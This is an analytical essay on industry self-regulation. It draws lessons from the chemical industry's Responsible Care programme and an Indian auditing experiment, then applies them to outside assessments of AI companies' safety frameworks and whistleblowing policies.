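In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls showed that most people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies hurt careful ones too. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted the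 Responsible Care code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such codes across US trade associations, observes that they emerge in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

The programme was partly about culture. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe it as an attempt to fundamentally change corporate culture. They say the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000.

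Members signed up to ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, the care of products after sale, and relations with neighbours, including emergency response. In their 2000 study *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox stress that the codes set standards for companies' practices but not for their results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could meet it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

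Each year a member assessed its own progress in implementing the codes and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association told companies to move "at the pace that's right for them" but expected them to report continued progress. Its stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code. When King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so, though it had begun to contact slow members and offer help. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the leniency, since it often restricts how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

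So the programme had a senior person's signature and an annual submission, but nobody outside the company had to check either.

### Why weak performers join

A scheme like this can attract the wrong members, a problem economists call adverse selection. If outsiders can't tell good companies from bad ones, and the scheme can't keep the bad ones out, membership is worth most to companies with something to hide. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because after an accident a member can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent.

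Free riding is a separate problem, and both members and non-members can do it. A better reputation for the industry helps every chemical company, including those that spend nothing to earn it. A member can sign the code and skip the expensive parts. Nash notes that companies which never join still enjoy many collective benefits of a trade association, such as those that may come from its lobbying. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that the problem arises because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, while the company responsible bears only part of the harm.

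Companies also have respectable reasons to join. A company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may gain from a common programme even if smaller firms free-ride on its efforts. A heavily polluting company may join to learn from cleaner ones. A scheme that recruits weak performers and then improves them has succeeded, so evaluating it requires knowing how members' emissions changed after they joined, as well as who joined.

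King and Lenox looked at both. They matched emissions data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal register of factory emissions, with employee counts. That gave them 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Raw tonnages would have been misleading, because the register includes both chlorine gas and food colouring. They weighted each chemical by the inverse of the quantity that triggers an emergency report if someone spills it. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit:

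*E\** = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

Here *s* is the facility's size, and King and Lenox estimated the coefficients separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A facility's relative emissions are its actual weighted emissions minus *E\**, on a standardised scale. A positive score means the facility is dirtier than predicted for its size and branch. They averaged each firm's facility scores, giving more weight to larger facilities.

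Firms with higher scores were more likely to be members in 1990, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. So were large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and firms whose names or brands were familiar to business students in a survey. The first two findings fit adverse selection, but they also fit dirty firms joining because they wanted help. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms later joined in large numbers or that clean ones left.

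### What happened to their emissions

Members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members' from 1990 to 1996. The gap was 0.045 points a year for firms and 0.021 for individual facilities, both statistically significant. These differences are small. A firm's score typically moved by about 0.4 points from one year to the next, roughly nine times the gap for firms.

King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compares each firm with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between firms that join and firms that don't. The estimated gap between firms grew to 0.070, but its margin of error grew more, and the result was no longer statistically significant. This test can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore warn against strongly asserting that the programme did harm. They are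 more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

King and Lenox also compared the yearly percentage fall in each firm's total weighted emissions before and after Responsible Care began, and this result is harder to dismiss. After 1990, the yearly fall grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. The difference remained significant when they compared each firm with itself. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members, in which case it improved their behaviour more than that of members.

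The same figures can also be interpreted more favorably to the members. If members reported emissions more carefully than other companies did, they would have looked dirtier than they were. If they had already made the easy cuts by 1990, they would have had less room to improve. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions also fell by nearly half over the period.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought the earlier result too weak to settle the matter, partly because of its data. King and Lenox had estimated the size of facilities in earlier years partly from a production ratio that factories report to the register, and factories report it unreliably. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

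Their larger concern was self-selection. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, and better than it is if they join because they were going to cut pollution anyway.

To get round this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed something that pushes a company to join without directly changing emissions at the plant they were studying. They used the circumstances of the company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of the work, and when Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly reduce emissions in Louisiana. For companies with a single plant, they had to rely on other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade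 association before the programme existed. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, fails if plants share what they learn, so that a clean-up in New Jersey makes one in Louisiana cheaper. Their statistical tests didn't detect a failure, though such tests can't prove the method is sound.

The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of the average decline.

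The 15.9 per cent estimate deserves some caution. In the earlier working paper, which covered 2,735 plants, the average effect on air pollution per employee wasn't statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Some variants of the analysis found increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The estimate varies too much with the sample and method to be a precise measure of harm, but neither version of the paper supports the idea that membership cut the average plant's pollution.

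The working paper also provides evidence of adverse selection. Members' plants had roughly 20 per cent higher pollution per employee than other plants with similar recorded characteristics, but the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent after correcting for which companies joined. Most of the gap therefore came from the kind of company that signed up. Some of the dirtiest members may have improved a little, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a statistically significant reduction for only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

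But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to accidents at 2,963 plants and found that membership improved participants' safety record. Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents, because an explosion wrecks the company's plant and may kill its staff, while people downwind bear much of the harm from routine emissions. A code without penalties may work fairly well where it helps companies do something they already want to do.

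Research on other voluntary programmes is also divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some economists find such programmes quite effective at reducing pollution, while others conclude with equal conviction that they are useless or worse.

### Certification arrives late

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's findings by saying that a modernised management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a later study of accidents in the industry, reports that independent third-party certification became compulsory for every participant in 2005, about 16 years after the scheme began. Neither pollution study covers any year after 2001, so their poor results apply only to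 the self-assessed programme.

Critics can claim some credit for the change. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report as saying that his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He is an interested party, but he and Lenox did argue in 2000 that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can investigate a company and have no competitive reason to spare or punish it. King now says effective schemes share several features, including impartial checks on compliance and outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, likewise concludes that the willing majority's compliance may depend on someone coercing the free riders.

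The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still publishes its members' results. *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* lists a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 39 per cent reduction in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions, among other gains. These gains may be real, but members-only figures can't show whether joining made any difference. In the 1990s, members' emissions fell, but non-members' improvement sped up much more. If an AI consortium announced steady progress on its members' safety culture, readers would likewise be unable to tell whether membership had contributed.

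### Gujarat: auditors who depended on the factories

Outside verification also has a history of failure. Under the auditee-pays model, the organisation being audited chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the customer. Financial auditing works this way in most of the world, and so does much of the credit-rating business.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reviews several attempts to reduce the conflict of interest. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and limited the other services that auditors may sell to their clients. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2008 New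 York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to up-front payment for their ratings. In each case the client still chose the auditor or agency. Another option is for ratings to be paid for by investors, who lose money when a rating is too generous. The paper cites research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

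Gujarat already had several of the usual safeguards. Since 1996 its High Court had required factories with high pollution potential to commission an environmental audit every year. An audit team needed set qualifications, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could audit no more than 15 factories a year. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and factories that failed to submit an audit could be closed or have their water and electricity cut off.

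Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information, and the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality. Audit prices were too low for every auditor to have been taking all the required readings. Auditors had to visit each factory in three seasons of the year, take samples and have a laboratory analyse them, which cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) for a typical textile plant. Factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000.

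The experiment covered all 473 factories that were eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile plants. From 2009, for two years, 233 of them came under new rules while 240 stayed under the old ones:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
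- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

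Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, where the auditors didn't know their readings might be checked. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

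The repeat readings did not cluster just under the limit. This rules out the innocent explanation for the cluster in the auditors' reports, which is that factories saved money by cleaning only enough to be legal. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, apparently because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

Under the old rules, the engineers found 56 per cent of readings across all pollutants within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported just under 85 per cent. Auditors had therefore falsely certified about 29 per cent of readings. Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of factories in the narrow band for chimney particles, while the engineers found 14 per cent there.

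Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, so better auditors don't explain the change. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old. Higher fees don't explain it either, because the fee rose by only 21,000 rupees on average, while doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. The firms were evidently capable of honest work all along, but the old system gave them little reason to do it.

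### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. Air pollution was also lower, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

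The average reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, and pollution hardly changed across three-quarters of the distribution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had their water or power cut off at least once as a penalty.

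The size of the effect depends partly on a few factories with very high readings under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine, because the same factories had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

They introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The timing suggests that accuracy pay may have mattered. Reported pollution under the new rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. That comparison isn't randomised, but nothing similar happened at the other factories.

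Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that the parts would work alone. If a central pool pays well but nobody repeats the readings, a factory can still bribe the auditor. If someone repeats the readings but factories keep choosing their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. So a company that adopts only the cheapest of these reforms and advertises its independence may have changed very little.

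### What carries over to culture

An assessor's judgement of a company's safety culture can't be checked with a probe, as a chimney reading can. But some of the Gujarat rules didn't depend on that kind of check. Taking the choice of assessor away from the company should help whatever is being assessed, because the assessor no longer has to fear losing the next contract. If anything, this change matters more for safety culture, because a lenient assessor can soften a verdict without making up any numbers.

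Strict random assignment would be awkward for AI companies. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that did much the same job, while the possible reviewers of an AI company have very different skills. A company may also have good reason to exclude a particular assessor, such as a close tie to a competitor. An outside body could draw a suitable team by lot from an approved list and let the company object only for stated reasons, which the final report would include. This limit is needed because a company that could reject names until it liked one would again be choosing its auditor.

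The central pool would be easy to adapt to AI. If all developers pay into a fund, none can threaten to take its money elsewhere. But if they also govern the fund, as utilities govern INPO, they still share an interest in mild grades for everyone. Someone outside the industry should assign the auditors and set their fee, even if the industry pays.

Outsiders can also use the fee as an easy check on the audit, as they could in Gujarat. If a company paid only a tenth of the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, a reader could reasonably question whether all the staff interviews took place.

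Repeat measurement can check only the factual parts of a safety-culture report. A second team can draw its own sample from the register of staff concerns, check the first team's findings against the correspondence, and recalculate survey results from the anonymous replies. It can also look for a cluster like the one in Gujarat. If company policy promises an answer within 14 days and a suspicious number of answers are dated day 13 or 14, the team should pull those files first. Honest people also finish work just before a deadline, so the cluster is only a reason to look, and the correspondence has to serve as the second measurement.

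The judgement itself is harder to check. Suppose one team concludes that engineers are afraid to delay a release, and a month later a second team concludes that they aren't. The first team may have been wrong, or the second may have met different people. Managers may have coached the staff in between, or the first round of interviews may have made everyone bolder. In Gujarat a factory's pollution also varied from day to day, but the researchers had hundreds of pairs of readings and could see that the auditors' errors tended to be in the same direction. With about a dozen AI companies, there would be too few pairs to separate bias from honest disagreement. Two teams could still assess the same company independently and publish both opinions, which would at least show readers how much the verdict depends on who gives it.

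Pay for accuracy shouldn't carry over to judgements of safety culture. If an assessor earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, its safest strategy would be to guess that team's opinion, which would usually be moderate and conventional. An assessor that noticed a real problem others were likely to miss would lose money by reporting it. A bonus could reasonably depend on whether the assessor copied dates correctly and reached the people it was supposed to interview, but not on its opinion of the culture.

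## Company questionnaires and outside grades

AI developers aren't subject to anything like Gujarat's audit rules. Outsiders comparing the companies' safety cultures mostly have to rely on companies' answers to questionnaires, and on the grades researchers give after reading those answers and other public documents. Neither method requires a company to open its records, so both are cheap, but a company can easily mislead outsiders if it wants to.

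### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the framework companies use to report how they apply the code's 11 actions. Companies had until 6 September 2024 to complete the pilot version, the *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024).

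The pilot mixed yes/no, multiple-choice and open-text questions. The OECD asked how a company identifies risks over a system's life, how it decides which risks are unreasonable, and when it runs tests. It asked whether the testing includes red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and whether independent outsiders do any of it. It also asked about the limitations of the company's quantitative tests. This is one of the better questions, because an honest answer gives readers something to follow up, and a company that reports no limitations is hard to believe.

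The questions about incidents bear more directly on a company's behaviour. The OECD asked whether outsiders can report incidents and vulnerabilities, whether the company rewards people who disclose them responsibly, and whether it keeps internal records of how it dealt with each report. A "yes" to the question about records is a modest claim, but it is useful because a later reviewer then knows that records should exist and can ask the company for them. The OECD also asked whether a company's test results inform what it does about risks, but any company would probably answer "yes" to that.

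The OECD collected the pilot responses only to improve the questionnaire, not to catch false answers. It also told companies to leave out confidential and proprietary information, because the code is voluntary and details about models can be sensitive. A register of staff concerns is confidential, so a company could tell the OECD that it keeps one but couldn't include the entries. The OECD did invite links to public documents such as safety frameworks, which a reader can use to check whether an answer matches the company's published policy, but not whether anyone follows that policy.

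Under the code, developers should also publish reports on what their systems can and can't do, and keep those reports up to date. The OECD asked companies how often they usually update them, so it relied on each company's description of its own practice.

Companies have since filed reports under the framework, and the OECD published a synthesis of them in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the synthesis one of the first comparative views of how AI companies govern themselves and manage risk. Whether a company has filed a report is also one of the index's indicators.

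### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, publishes the index twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

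The institute's staff gathered company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. In April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, with nearly half the questions about whistleblowing. They arranged the evidence by indicator and sent it to seven outside experts, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. One of them, Robert Trager, joined the panel for this edition. He co-wrote the paper that drew lessons for AI industry bodies from aviation and nuclear power.

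Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise from A to F, using written descriptions of each grade. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
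|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place, but its table lists a C. The C fits better with the other grades, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute evidently rounds down (it did not raise Anthropic's 2.66 to a B-).

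Press reports aren't a safe source for the lower ranks. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) accurately led with Anthropic's first place and the industry's overall failure. But the AFP story in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, when the institute ranked Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The story also contradicts itself by placing xAI seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek. Some of the ranks mean little anyway. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point, so a slightly different score from a single reviewer could have reversed them.

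The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on Anthropic's B for governance or some gave an A and others a C. The spread would be worth knowing because a company's culture is so debatable.

### What the survey adds, and what silence costs

The institute prints the companies' survey answers in full, including some disclosures that a company would be unlikely to put in a press release. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to explain how its outside tests relate to internal use. Meta said that it was still developing a procedure for staff to report AI risks anonymously. Google described parts of its unpublished whistleblowing policy.

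For this edition, the institute also asked companies about their financial and governance ties to their outside evaluators. It concluded that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limit the independence of the people who test their models, and that other companies disclose too little about whether evaluators are free to publish. This dependence is milder than that of the auditors on factories in Gujarat, and the institute could detect it with a couple of survey questions.

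But Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, although xAI had answered every previous one. Not answering lowers a company's score directly, because one of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company completed the survey. It can also lower the score indirectly, because the institute gives zero to any feature of a whistleblowing policy on which it has no information. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so a company with a healthy safety culture could get a bad grade for not answering.

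The institute says it can't independently verify the claims of companies that answer its questionnaire and has to assume that official reports are truthful. This assumption benefits those companies, and the institute calls it a significant limitation. It also concedes that its focus on what it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture.

One of the indicators is harder to defend because it measures agreement with a policy position rather than safe conduct. The institute records whether each company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could treat its safety staff extremely well and still reject that statement. However, this is only one of 37 indicators, and reviewers could ignore it.

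Changes in grade between editions are also hard to interpret. Since the previous edition, xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh. In that time it stopped answering the survey, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors. The index can't show how much each of these contributed to the fall.

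### What the governance grade measures

Governance and accountability is the domain closest to safety culture. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is legal structure, where Anthropic gets credit for a trust that can appoint a growing share of its board and is run by people with no financial stake in the company.

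The institute rated the policies on 29 features, each from 0 to 10, and averaged the ratings. It drew most of the features from an international standard, the EU's whistleblowing directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some specific to AI. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored more than 1.0.

The individual scores are more informative than the averages. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for giving feedback to the person who made it within three months, while Anthropic got zero for both. This is a gap in Anthropic's policy, since hearing back about a concern is part of one of the IAEA's traits of safety culture. Anthropic was the only company with full marks for a system that lets staff exchange messages with investigators anonymously. It also got full marks on every feature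 specific to AI, including protection for people who report that the company has broken its own safety framework.

All nine companies scored zero for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation closes, for measuring how well their reporting systems work, and for having an outsider certify those systems. These features would be among the most useful to a checker. Without figures on how many reports a company received, how long it took to handle them and how many people appealed, outsiders have nothing to compare with a register of concerns. The institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so large companies can evidently do this.

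The institute's notes on good practice in treating people who speak up include an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". If this means 70 per cent of all staff, as the wording suggests, a company with a 60 per cent response rate couldn't show that it had met the standard. The institute also looks for no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months, and asks reviewers to give recent evidence twice the weight of older evidence so that companies get credit for reform.

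The evidence on how companies treat people who speak out comes largely from court cases and the press, and much of it does not concern AI safety. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021, months after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The evidence on Google includes a sales employee's claim of retaliation, which a British judge dismissed.

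Cases like these reveal something about how a company treats people who embarrass it, and engineers hear about them. But they are weak evidence of how it would treat a tester who wanted to delay a model's release. Meta's case is the most relevant because it concerns an agreement not to criticise the company, and such agreements could also silence someone with a safety concern. The reviewers cited this case as a reason for marking Meta down despite a reasonable written policy.

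The institute found no public record of disputes with whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. Some said there wasn't much to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. An empty register of concerns is hard to interpret in the same way. The problem is worse for the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, because China, according to the institute, has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers.

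### Twelve frameworks, scored line by line

A narrower method is to score only what companies have promised in their safety frameworks and ignore their survey answers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this for the twelve companies that had published a framework, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

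The graders used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The graders scored each company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means the company's framework doesn't mention the matter, 50 means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 means the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

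One researcher first scored three of the groups, and another scored governance. Two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published the passage and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can point to the disputed sentence. This is a clear advantage over the confidential grades in the index.

The overall scores are low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere came last with 8. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance, where the median company scored 20. They suggest that companies could borrow many governance practices from older industries but haven't, while some methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

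The companies gave little detail about who is responsible for safety. Eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises management on risk, although OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. The index's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group.

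Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for involving internal auditors in managing AI risk. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 per cent. Promises of outside audits were somewhat more common. G42 and Anthropic scored highest, with 90 and 75 per cent, for promising to commission compliance reviews about once a year. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, so none of the frameworks rules out a publication veto, the assessed company's right to stop a reviewer from publishing.

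Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture, meaning whether staff pay attention to risk in their daily work. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 per cent. Its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of trouble. These practices are specific enough that a reviewer could ask for the date of the last drill. xAI scored 50 per cent, partly for a statement that it may survey employees for their views on future developments in AI. That score seems generous, because xAI doesn't promise to conduct the survey, and asking staff for predictions wouldn't show whether they take risks seriously.

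Scores for encouraging staff to speak up varied more:

- Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent. Both offer anonymous reporting, and Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.
- Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent.
- OpenAI scored 25 per cent.
- The other seven scored 10 per cent or less, most of them zero. (Stelling and colleagues say eight in their text, but their own table of scores shows seven.)

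These scores hardly affect the totals. Speaking up is one of three equally weighted criteria for culture, culture makes up a tenth of governance, and governance makes up a quarter of the whole. If a company went from 0 to 100 per cent on speaking up, its overall score would rise by less than one percentage point. Readers interested in safety culture will learn more from the individual scores than from the totals.

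Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high scores need to be read with caution. An organisation that grades a document it helped to write will naturally find much of what it was looking for. The researchers also acknowledge that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they face less pressure to carry them out. The study is also out of date on Anthropic, whose framework it scored as it stood in May 2025, before the company dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally.

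The study and the index aren't fully independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading. If both rank a company's framework near the top, their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if each team had chosen its own indicators and gathered its own evidence.

### Why xAI scored 75 per cent and an F

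Five companies appear in both exercises, and their results on speaking up differ widely.

| Company | Speaking up, as promised in the safety framework | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Governance grade in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | 0% | 4.7 | D+ |

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI its 75 per cent because its framework commits to protecting whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Together with its scores for leadership and risk culture, this gave xAI 58 per cent for culture, the second-highest of the twelve companies after Anthropic's 63. The reviewers for the index gave xAI an F for governance, a grade their guidelines define as having no credible accountability framework.

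Some evidence suggests that xAI makes good promises and breaks them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

However, both whistleblowing scores judge what xAI has written, so the gap between them doesn't show that xAI broke a promise. The institute based its 1.0 on xAI's answers to its Winter 2025 survey, because xAI has no public policy and didn't answer in 2026. Most of the gap comes from how much detail each team wanted. Stelling and colleagues gave substantial credit for a commitment to protect people who report problems, while the institute looked for 29 separate features and found few of them. The institute gave xAI high marks for offering several ways to report and for protecting people who make honest mistakes,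 but it found no list of forbidden forms of retaliation and no statement that confidentiality agreements can't stop someone from reporting a danger.

The institute may have been too harsh in at least one place. It quotes xAI's commitment to protect employees who take concerns to government agencies, yet gives xAI zero for protecting people who report AI risks to regulators and other outside safety bodies. The commitment covers only imminent threats to public safety, but it deserves a score above zero.

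xAI's F covers more than its whistleblowing policy. In 2024 the company quietly gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose. There is little evidence on how xAI treats critics. The institute lists only one incident at the company, a 2025 leak by employees who were uneasy about a project that recorded their faces to train Grok, and no case of retaliation.

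Google DeepMind and Meta, by contrast, did better in the index than in the framework study. Their safety frameworks scored zero on speaking up, but the institute gave both companies credit for whistleblowing rules in other documents, which a study of frameworks alone will miss. OpenAI also has a separate policy on raising concerns, which helps explain why it did much better in the index.

Neither result shows whether an engineer at xAI could safely object to a release. Both teams worked from outside the company and could not read a register of concerns or interview staff in private. Their scores are better used to decide what to ask. At xAI, for example, a reviewer could first ask for the full whistleblowing policy, and then for the names of any agencies that employees had contacted under it.

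### Is the index unfair to open models?

When AFP asked Mistral about ranking last, the French company replied that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing AI models. In NDTV's version of the story, AFP explains that Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response.

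Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new data). A company that lets people download a model has little control over what they do with it. Another gives companies credit for publishing the standing instructions they give their models, but people who run a downloaded model can write their own. But openness also helps in places. The institute notes that Mistral's downloadable models give outside safety researchers deep access, which closed developers have to arrange specially.

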